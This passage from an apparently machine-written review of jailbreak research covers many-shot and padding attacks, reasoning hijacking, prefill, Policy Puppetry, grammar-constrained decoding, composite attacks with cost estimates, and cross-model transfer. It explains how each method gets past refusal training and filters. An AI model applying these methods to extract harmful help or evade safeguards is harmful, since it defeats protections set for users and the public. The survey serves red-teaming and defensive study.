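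They also tried removing the markers that separate user turns from assistant turns, so the attacker had to invent substitutes. This alone eliminated jailbreaks at 48 examples on three of four test sets. In the 2024 study, changing the labels hadn't altered the slope and had seemed to make the attack more effective. The two results are partly compatible, because the 2024 study tested changed labels only on insults, the one set where removing the markers didn't flatten the slope in the later study.

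### Long text without examples

Zhou and colleagues argue that a model has limited attention to spread over its input. If so, any long text might weaken refusal, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful and harmless tasks that the agents could complete without it. As random padding grew to 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to 10% according to the paper's abstract, but to half its original level according to the main text. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

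Grok's lower refusal rate isn't evidence of a successful attack, because its score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero by 200,000 tokens. An agent that can't complete any task is no use to an attacker, even if it rarely refuses. As with encoding attacks, the model must still be capable of doing what the attacker asks. The padding did more damage when it came after the task than before it.

A rise in refusals also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become safer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on harmless questions based on false premises. Claude Haiku refused 0% of them with 2,000 tokens of context and 89.6% with 128,000. Since the questions were harmless, this rise had little to do with safety, and the same may be true of some of the extra refusals in other long-context tests. Hadeliya and colleagues suspected this of the refusals in their own tests.

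The content of the text may matter as much as its length. *LongSafety* (2025) put text related to a sensitive topic before each instruction and varied the amount. Llama 3.1 models gave fewer safe answers as the text grew. GPT-4o's safety rate fell sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. Dilution can't easily explain that drop, since 500 words is very little text for that model.

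*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests a related weakness in 15 frontier models. It scatters fragments of a harmful request through up to 64,000 tokens, then asks a neutral question that the model can answer only by combining the fragments. The model has to infer the harmful aim, but it has all the information it needs to do so, unlike in the decomposition attacks in the previous section.

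### Long reasoning before an answer

Reasoning models add long text of their own before they answer. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that longer reasoning made refusal less reliable, contrary to what some earlier research had suggested. In a small first test with 100 harmful requests, the open model s1-32B complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning short, 51% when it reasoned normally and 80% when they prompted it to reason for longer.

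One attack makes a model reason at length about something harmless before it deals with the harmful request. On 100 HarmBench requests, it succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 Mini and 94% on Claude Sonnet 4. The best of three earlier attacks on reasoning models succeeded between 22% and 69% of the time on the same four models. All four models date from 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced.

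An attacking model wrote the prompts and revised them after seeing each answer, so the attack isn't purely human-crafted, and long reasoning alone can't explain its success. The results for GPT-5 mini also complicate that explanation, because a higher reasoning setting didn't clearly raise the success rate. The rate was 72% at the lowest setting, 76% at the next and 68% at the highest, a negligible difference with only 50 requests. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that this setting may not directly control how much a model writes.

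Better evidence for dilution comes from Qwen3-14B, an open model in which Zhao and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal. Removing this pattern raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. The pattern weakened as the harmless reasoning before a harmful request grew from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues call this effect "refusal dilution" and found that the model's attention to the harmful words also decreased.

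### What limits these attacks now

Many-shot prompts are expensive because the attacker pays for the full text on every attempt, and the longest ones in the 2024 study were about 100 times the length of the popular templates that Chu's team measured. Someone also has to produce hundreds of examples. An uncensored model can write them, but a person who has such a model may be able to ask it the question directly, so the attack is mainly worthwhile when the target is more capable. The basic version also requires API access, because ordinary chat services don't let users insert an invented conversation history. Context windows were once too short for these prompts, but according to Anthropic, the limit grew from around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more for some models by April 2024.

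A filter that reads the entire prompt is probably the most serious barrier. A many-shot prompt is repetitive and usually full of openly harmful exchanges, so it is far easier to spot than a question split across several accounts. An attacker can disguise the format or choose milder examples, but the filter still has hundreds of examples in which to detect the attack. Padding and long reasoning are less conspicuous, but a separate classifier doesn't share the target model's reasoning, so it can still detect a harmful answer after the target's refusal has weakened.

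Training on many-shot prompts also helps if it includes prompts as long as those an attacker could send. For a model that accepts a million tokens, some training examples would have to be far longer than the 8,192-token context that Ackerman and Panickssery used.

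## Prefilled answers and forced output formats

These techniques target the answer more than the request. In *prefix injection*, the user asks for a particular opening, and in *refusal suppression*, the user forbids the usual words of refusal. Both were introduced earlier. In *prefill*, the caller writes the opening of the answer through the service's programming interface (API). In a *forced output format*, the user demands an answer that has no natural place for a refusal, such as a table, a program or a data file with fixed fields.

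| Technique | How someone might use it on the password assistant | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | Ask it to begin with "The password is" | Any chat |
| Refusal suppression | Tell it not to apologise or say that it can't help | Any chat |
| Prefill | Write "The password is" as the start of the assistant's own turn | An API that allows prefill, or a copy of the weights |
| Forced format, requested | Ask for a table with a column for the password | Any chat |
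| Forced format, enforced | Have software reject anything but a completed password field | An API that offers this, or a copy of the weights |

Prefills and enforced formats constrain a model's output directly, whereas a model can ignore a request for a set opening or a table. Prefix injection and refusal suppression exploit competing objectives. Prefix injection was also part of the best-performing pair of techniques in the Sapienza challenge.

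### Why the opening matters

Each token a model writes depends on the request and on everything already in the answer. When a user asks the assistant for the password, "I" (as in "I can't share that") is a much more likely first token than "The". An answer that starts with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal, but one that starts with "The password is" most likely continues with a password, because text that starts this way rarely turns into a refusal.

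Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that the assistant opens with "The password is" in one of every 1,000 answers to a plain request, and that it then gives the real password 95% of the time. The chance of a leak is

0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095, or about 0.1%

A prefill sets the first factor to 1, so the chance rises to 95%.

Suppose a second assistant uses the same opening just as rarely but then stops and refuses 98% of the time. It leaks the password in 0.002% of answers to plain requests and 2% of answers with a prefill. A tester who sent each assistant 100 plain requests would probably see no leaks and think them equally safe. Over 1,000 plain requests, though, the first assistant would have about a 61% chance of leaking the password at least once, compared with 2% for the second. An attacker who keeps asking can therefore exploit the same weakness as one who uses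 a prefill.

### Shallow safety alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers, which they call *shallow safety alignment*. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, two open models now well out of date, with the base versions, which had no refusal training.

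On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama-2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. When the researchers began the base models' answers with openings like these, Llama-2's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A developer could therefore make a base model look fairly safe just by teaching it to start with a refusal.

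To check whether safety training had worked this way, the team took harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured how much the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

Qi and colleagues think ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

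The team also used the beginnings of the harmful answers as prefills. Llama-2 gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time with prefills of five tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with 40. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens. The longer prefills may also have supplied some of the harmful content.

### Training a model to recover

The proposed remedy is to train on answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 such examples and retrained the chat version of Llama-2 on them, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. The refusal came first in half of the safety training and followed between one and 100 tokens of a harmful answer in the rest.

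| Attack on Llama-2 7B | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness. In a standard comparison, judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But the test prefills, like those used in training, were the beginnings of harmful answers, and they were no longer than the training ones, so the tests don't show how well the model would resist other kinds of openings.

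Later work addresses this gap. *INSEP* (2026) trains refusals against 86 agreeable openings that range from formal to terse and include headings and numbered steps, then tests the model on other openings. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses harmful text at each position in an answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, and the model resisted prefills better.

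A model's internal activity may still indicate harm after its refusal has failed. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant turn into the middle of an answer and reads the model's internal activity at that point. This activity clearly separates harmful answers from harmless ones, and does so better as the answer gets longer. The activity at the answer's latest word gives a much weaker signal. A service could use the inserted marker to stop a harmful answer partway through, but someone running an open model could leave the check out.

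### Which services accept prefill

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* once recommended prefill as a powerful way to skip preambles, enforce a format or keep a character consistent in role-play. In 2024, Qi's team pointed out that attackers could use the same feature, as other researchers had just begun to do.

Anthropic has since withdrawn prefill from several models. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 launched in February without prefill support, and since their release in June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have returned an error for any request that includes a prefill. The notes for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, warn that prefills written for Haiku 4.5 can fail, which implies that Haiku 4.5 accepts them. Anthropic's API reference page, *Create a Message*, still explains how to use prefill on models that support it.

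Security may not be the only reason for the change. Anthropic said in its earlier guide that prefill didn't work with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers, and Fable 5 always reasons first.

Other companies have offered prefill too. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine wrote in February 2026 that several providers' APIs supported it.

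A provider can withdraw prefill only from a model that runs on its own servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs the software that feeds it text, and can put any words at the start of the answer. The developer can't recall the copies that people already have, though it can train the next version to recover from a bad opening.

### Prefill on open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI tested 23 prefill strategies on 50 open-weight models, using 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People devised the strategies, and an uncensored model wrote most of the prefills. Each strategy had five prefills per request. An attack counted as successful only if two AI judges both rated the answer seriously harmful.

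On most of the large recent models, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests. Trying all 115 openings raised success to nearly 100%. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, with success rates of about 32% for the best strategy and 75% for all of them. As a baseline, the team asked each model 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 still gave harmful answers to 83% of requests, so prefill explains only a small part of its near-total failure. Most of the other models resisted plain requests much better. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

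The wording of the prefill made a large difference. Averaged over six models, a general offer to help succeeded 19.6% of the time and an offer that named the task 47.1%. Openings that imitated an internal system message succeeded 73.7% of the time.

Reasoning models often wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because the harmful material was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. Someone running the model locally can read the reasoning, but a hosted service can hide it, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

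When the team prefilled the reasoning of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, all the strategies together succeeded on only 25% of requests. When the team skipped the reasoning, the figure rose to at least 99%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by 10 to 54 points from 96.2%, depending on the prefill. An opening written for this model succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points, so the jailbreak tax depended heavily on the method. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

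### Whether prefill belongs on the list

Prefill arguably isn't a human-crafted jailbreak, because it depends on permission to write in the assistant's turn rather than on clever wording. A chat user without that permission can't attempt it, and a provider can stop it by changing the API, without improving the model's judgement.

An attacker who has a model's weights can also edit out its refusals. Prefilling is easier, but it gives this attacker little that they couldn't get another way. In tests by Struppek and colleagues, edited versions of three models gave harmful answers to between 78% and 98% of requests, roughly the same as all the prefills combined. GPT-5.2, as judge, usually chose the edited model's answers for the two Qwen models and the prefilled answers for gpt-oss-120b.

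Prefill still fits the definition. It works through text that the model reads, without changing the weights, and its success depends heavily on the words a person chooses. Excluding it because of the access it needs would also mean excluding other attacks in earlier sections, such as many-shot prompts with an invented history and personas in the system prompt. It's better to keep prefill on the list and state the access required with every result, because a 90% success rate on a downloaded model doesn't show what a stranger could do in a chat window.

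### Policy Puppetry

The best-known attack based on format, Policy Puppetry, needs no special access. The security company HiddenLayer announced it in April 2025 and described it as a single template that works unchanged against almost all frontier models. McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, explain that the prompt imitates a policy or configuration file, so the model treats the user's text as rules it should obey. In one demonstration, a healthcare chatbot instructed to refuse medical questions produced a treatment plan.

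The evidence for the wider claim is a table of 21 models from eight providers, with screenshots of harmful answers from seven of them. The table marks every model as vulnerable, though OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview were vulnerable only "with minor adjustments". It doesn't give the number of requests or attempts, a success rate or a baseline. One success would be enough for a "Yes", so the table doesn't show whether the template met FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters of requests. HiddenLayer's post also recommends a product that the company sells to detect such attacks.

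SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* and Futurism's *Enriching Uranium With Dr. Cuddy* repeated HiddenLayer's claim. Their coverage made the technique famous but did not independently confirm the claim.

It is also unclear how much the file format contributed. The full template adds role-play, altered spelling and a ban on common refusal phrases, so it combines several jailbreak techniques, including refusal suppression. McCauley and colleagues report that it worked in several formats and didn't need to be strict code. This makes the template more flexible but weakens the idea that models fail because the text looks like a policy file. Testing the same role-play and wording in ordinary paragraphs would help settle the question. The models in the table are also out of date.

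### Formats that software enforces

Academic work on structured output studies a stronger kind of control called *constrained decoding*. The caller supplies a grammar or a schema (a description of the fields an answer must contain), and at each step software blocks any token that would make the answer invalid. Developers use this to get output that other programs can read.

If the schema for the password assistant allows only an eight-letter field, the assistant can't write a sentence refusing the request. Suppose the assistant would normally refuse 99% of the time, give the real password 0.6% of the time and invent one 0.4% of the time. If the software removes the refusals and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%, the assistant gives the real password 60% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. A scoring rule that checked only for refusals would count all of these answers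 as successful attacks, including the false passwords.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) studies the same effect in programming, where a refusal in ordinary prose isn't valid code. The method changes neither the prompt nor the model. Most earlier research had used constrained decoding to enforce safety rules.

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) treats the schema as a separate way to attack the model. One of its attacks puts harmful text in the schema, where a filter that checks only the prompt will miss it. Another splits the text between the prompt and the schema, so a filter has to check them together, as with the decomposition attacks described earlier.

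Developers still have some control over the form of an answer after prefill is withdrawn. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can no longer force that model to call a software tool, but it still supports output that follows a schema. It also has safety classifiers, which report a refusal in a status field outside the answer, so a classifier can still refuse when the schema leaves the model no room to do so.

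## Combining several techniques in one attack

Policy Puppetry and DAN are both *composite jailbreaks*, which use two or more techniques at once. A composite is worth using only if it works better than the best of its techniques alone, and better than simply trying each one in a separate prompt.

### When the whole beats its parts

Suppose an input filter and refusal training both protect the password in the earlier example. Technique X gets past the filter 40% of the time and past refusal training 5% of the time, and technique Y does the reverse. If getting past one safeguard doesn't affect the chance of getting past the other, either technique alone succeeds 2% of the time:

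0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02

If one prompt uses both techniques and each keeps its full effect, the prompt gets past each safeguard 40% of the time:

0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

The composite therefore succeeds 16% of the time, compared with only about 4% for trying X and Y in separate prompts. The composite does better because each technique makes up for the other's weakness. Combining two techniques that both beat the filter but fail against refusal training would help much less.

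This advantage is easy to lose. If the combined prompt is so complicated that the model interprets it correctly only half the time, the success rate drops to 8%. If it looks so strange that the filter lets through 10% of attempts instead of 40%, the rate drops to 4%, which is no better than trying X and Y separately.

By the same arithmetic, a third safeguard that stops the combined prompt 95% of the time would cut the success rate from 16% to 0.8%, if the safeguards fail independently. But Gleave warns that defences which rely on the same internal activity of a model can fail together, according to the show notes for *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, his interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

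### Tests on older models

Wei and colleagues tested three composites in 2023, on the same 32 requests as their single techniques. Each composite extended the one before it.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Three techniques, each used alone | 22%, 25%, 34% | 0%, 16%, 38% |
| The same three combined | 56% | 66% |
| Four combined | 69% | 84% |
| Six combined | 94% | 81% |

On Claude, the first composite clearly worked better than trying its three techniques separately. The techniques succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 requests, so separate attempts could have succeeded on 17 at most, while the composite succeeded on 21. The comparison is inconclusive for GPT-4, because separate attempts could have succeeded on 11 to 26 requests, depending on how much the successes overlapped, and the composite succeeded on 18.

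Adding more techniques didn't always help. On a larger set of 317 requests, the six-part composite did better than the four-part one on GPT-4 (93% against 86%) but about the same on Claude (87% against 89%).

Composites also failed in both of the ways described above. They didn't work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't follow such complicated prompts even when the request was harmless. The role-play template AIM, also a composite, succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4, but Claude v1.3 always refused it. The familiar role-play may have been enough to make the whole attack fail on Claude.

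Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *h4rm3l*, automated the search for combined attacks. They wrote each jailbreak as a short program of steps that change a request's text. In each round, a language model read 15 example programs and proposed 20 new ones. The researchers tested each new program on five harmful requests and added the programs with above-average success to the pool of examples.

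Across 10,460 of these attacks, success generally rose with the number of steps. This fits the idea that combined techniques are stronger, but the comparison wasn't controlled. The search kept building on whatever had worked, so attacks with more steps may also have been more refined. The scores are also rough, because each came from five requests and the automated judge matched human labels on 78% of the labelled answers.

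The researchers then tested the best attacks on 50 requests. The top success rates ranged from 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet to 94% on GPT-4o. For each model, the top rate was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than that of the best existing attack they tried. The Claude figure is probably too low for a fair comparison, because Anthropic had noticed the harmful traffic and put extra filters on the team's account.

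The automated search found more effective attacks when it could use human-devised techniques as ready-made steps. Its 20 best attacks on GPT-4o then averaged more than 80% success by the tenth round, compared with less than 70% even after 80 rounds when it had only two general-purpose steps.

All of these models are out of date. The six static templates that Franco tested on Claude models in 2026 came from *h4rm3l* and almost never worked. But he apparently used them one at a time, so his results are weak evidence about attacks that combine techniques.

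### How FAR.AI tested composites

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of attacks that combine techniques on recent models, the FAR.AI study whose main results came up earlier. The team assembled 67 techniques, adapting most of them from papers, code repositories and forums and devising a few themselves. They rewrote public prompts instead of copying them, because developers tend to block the exact wording of a well-known jailbreak.

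Each technique has one of four roles:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request and could be used alone.
- 21 augmentations support the request without containing it.
- 17 transformations change the form of the text, or turn it into another medium such as an image.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

Every attack had one core strategy and at most one transformation, since models often can't read text that has been transformed several times. This still left more than 100 million possible combinations. Software drew 1,000 of them for the random search, and one experienced red-teamer chose 500 for the expert-guided search. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly, so the expert couldn't keep using one favourite strategy.

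The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim. As a baseline, the team sent each request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. The jailbreaks therefore account for nearly all of the successes described below.

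Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team used a three-stage funnel. They judged each attack separately for each model and domain:

1. The attack faced eight requests and went on if it succeeded on at least four.
2. It faced 24 new requests and went on if it succeeded on at least half.
3. It faced all 72 requests in the domain and counted as universal if it reached the 75% threshold.

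The early stages were meant to save money without discarding good attacks. If every request is equally hard, an attack that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing the eight-request first stage. An attack that works 50% of the time still has a 64% chance, so the first stage alone would have produced many false positives.

An AI judge counted an answer as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details that the team had listed in advance. The team checked the judge against human labels for 600 answers. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. If it missed successes at the same rate everywhere, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69%, below the 75% threshold for counting as universal. The reported number of universal jailbreaks is therefore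 probably too low.

Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate. Timm and colleagues argue that checking wouldn't change the ranking of the models, partly because *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) indicates that the jailbreak tax (the drop in performance caused by a jailbreak) disappears as models become more capable.

### What the two searches found

The table gives the results from July 2026.

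| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (1,000 attacks) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided search (500 attacks) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several domains.

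The expert did better mainly by choosing better techniques. Random search used many that made almost no difference or even lowered the success rate, and the expert left those out. But expert guidance didn't reveal new kinds of weakness. Grok and Gemini did worst in largely the same domains against the random attacks and the expert's.

According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave thinks people are better at spotting patterns that will generalise than "hill-climbing" searches, which improve an attack step by step. FAR.AI's experiment doesn't test this, because its random search didn't use earlier results to guide later attempts. The experiment also relied on one expert, and many of the 385 successes on Grok are variations on that person's preferred techniques.

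Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Google's service blocked nearly all of the plain biology requests before Gemini could answer, but almost none of the requests in other domains. Such an extra safeguard could explain why biology was harder, but it can't be the whole explanation for the strongest models. OpenAI's service blocked fewer than a fifth of the plain requests about chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons before GPT-5.6 Sol could answer, yet neither search found a universal jailbreak for those requests.

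### What the cost figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages. The team divided its random search spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

The cost is different for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. Many successful attacks are near-copies of each other, so finding the first may take longer than one would expect from the average. The attacker also has to test an attack many times to be sure that it's reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and then confirms the promising ones on about 100. Outside biology, this attacker would spend $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. Without the eight-request test, the cost would be $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on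 Gemini.

The figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound. If three in every 1,000 combinations were universal, a random search of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

After finding none, the team could be 95% confident that the true share was below roughly three in 1,000. An attacker would then need to try more than 300 combinations on average, which the team estimated would cost at least $14,200. The same bound applies to biology on Grok and Gemini, because the search found none there either.

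FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the gap between the models as "over a hundredfold". That figure compares an average for Grok with a lower bound calculated by the second method. Using the second method for both figures gives a gap of at least 69 to 139 times for Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times for Gemini. The ranking stays the same, and the true gaps could be much larger.

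The post also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support this, because it counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

These figures leave out the work of building FAR.AI's software and apply only to this set of techniques, so they don't show what a real attack would cost. Someone with a better technique could spend far less than $14,200.

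### Adaptive attacks and the Minimal Standard

In FAR.AI's study, Timm and colleagues tested only static attacks because revising every combination for every request, as adaptive attacks require, would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models, where static attacks stop making progress.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are limited evidence because they come from a static test, in which an attacker can't revise a combined attack after it fails. An attacker who can tell which safeguard blocked the attack can replace the technique that failed and keep the rest.

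In Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, an adaptive search that explored several versions of each prompt succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1, while static templates never exceeded 0.2%. These rates can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's, because Franco used a much broader set of harmful requests and scored the answers differently. His search also tailored each prompt to one request, so its 5% success rate against Fable 5 is consistent with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak for that model.

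FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* with the leaderboard. It requires that no known or easily found combination of these techniques can reliably get usable help with the weapons and cyberattacks covered by the test. Meeting the standard doesn't show that a model is secure, but an attacker can break a model that fails it using accessible techniques that other developers already defend against.

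A low bar is reasonable, because a developer can't excuse a failure by saying that the attack was exotic. But it is a weak way to compare the best models. FAR.AI's test can't show whether the two strongest models are safer than their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, because the test found no universal jailbreak in any of the four.

To meet the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning. They also recommend testing both individual prompts and combinations. In the example above, a developer that tests X and Y only separately could find a 2% success rate for each and miss the 16% rate for the two combined.

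### Ingredients and attacks

There is good evidence that attacks combining several techniques are common. In the Sapienza challenge, Giarrusso and colleagues found role-play 331 times as part of a combined attack. The 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, most of them by experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, also range from single techniques to combinations of several. If most strong attacks combine techniques, the six families in this report describe parts of attacks more than whole attacks.

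It is less certain that the strongest attacks must combine techniques. The Cognitive Revolution reports that almost none of FAR.AI's techniques work alone, but the published figures measure how much each one adds to random combinations, not how well it works by itself. The past-tense and many-shot results also show that some single techniques have been very effective on older models.

A success rate for a whole family is hard to interpret if its techniques usually appear in combinations. In FAR.AI's test, some techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped only in some cases. An encoding might do nothing against a model without an input filter but be essential against a model with one. Its average success rate would then depend on which models the researchers chose and which techniques they combined it with.

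FAR.AI's four roles partly address this problem by classifying each technique by what it contributes to an attack. Role-play, for example, can carry the request itself or only support another technique that carries it. A useful description of a combined attack would therefore give each technique's role as well as its family.

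## Transfer between models and providers

Researchers use the word *transfer* for three different things:

- Text transfer: the same prompt works unchanged on another model.
- Strategy transfer: the same idea works on another model after someone rewords it.
- Version transfer: the same prompt still works on a later version of the model.

When papers say that a jailbreak transfers, most mean that the same text works on another model. A strategy can also transfer when the text does not. For example, a user might get a password out of one company's assistant with a fictional scene at a castle gate. A rival's assistant might refuse that message but reveal the password in response to a similar scene in a bank.

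An attack strategy can work on two models even when the prompts it produces for one barely transfer to the other. When Chu and colleagues ran PAIR, the automated rewriting attack, directly against GPT-4, it succeeded on 80% of questions. PAIR also worked on Vicuna, but the prompts it developed there succeeded on only 40% of questions when the team replayed them on GPT-4, barely more than the 38% that GPT-4 answered when asked plainly.

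### Why the baseline matters

A template that succeeds on two models may not have transferred, because the second model might have answered the same requests without it. Suppose the template gets answers to 70 of 100 harmful requests on both model A and model B. Without the template, A answers 10 of the requests and B answers 70. The template added 60 answers on A and none on B, so there is no evidence of transfer, even though its success rate is the same on both models.

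Subtracting the totals can also hide transfer. With the template, B might answer 15 requests it had refused before and refuse 15 it had answered, leaving the total unchanged. Comparing the two results request by request is better. Repeating the plain requests also helps, since models don't always give the same answer.

The measures in the benchmark by Xu and colleagues don't subtract the baseline. Their transfer ratio is

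transfer ratio = success rate on the target model / success rate on the source model

where the source is the model for which the attacker developed the prompts. In the example above, the ratio is 70/70 = 1, which looks like perfect transfer. Their concentration index adds up the squares of each model's share of an attack's total success. For ten models it ranges from 0.1, if the attack works equally well on all of them, to 1, if it works on only one. A template that did nothing would also score 0.1 if all ten models had the same baseline compliance.

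### ChatGPT prompts on other models

Shen and colleagues tried 55 prompts from their large clusters on six models from 2022 and 2023. The prompts were written mostly for ChatGPT. The table shows the results for all 390 questions and for the 30 about illegal activity.

| Model | All questions, plain | All questions, jailbreak | Illegal activity, plain | Illegal activity, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
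| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 1.3% | 54.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 11.3% | 46.8% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 77.3% | 77.2% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 6.7% | 52.6% |

Dolly had the highest success rate, but the jailbreaks had almost no effect on it because it answered nearly everything even without them. The jailbreaks raised PaLM 2's success rate on questions about illegal activity by almost 37 points. Its overall average barely changed because the same prompts made it refuse many questions on other subjects, such as legal opinions, that it normally answered. The prompts therefore transferred to every model except Dolly, at least for requests that the models usually refused.

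Chu and colleagues found a clearer failure of transfer. The role-play template AIM succeeded on 99% of questions with GPT-3.5 and 88% with PaLM 2, but on none with Llama-3 8B. That model answered 39% of the same questions when asked plainly. Attacks developed on Vicuna also did worse than plain questions on all three Llama models tested. Chu and colleagues suggest that these models detect unusual features of jailbreak prompts as well as harmful requests.

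### Transfer tables from 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues developed attacks on four source models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and replayed them on three others: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The table covers four methods based on human-devised strategies. The source averages and the last column are calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Method | Average success on sources | Average success on targets | Published transfer ratio | Targets' average divided by sources' |
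|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 48% | 36% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Translation | 30% | 19% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Splitting the request (DrAttack) | 26% | 11% | 2.62 | 0.44 |
| Ciphers (CipherChat) | 29% | 4% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

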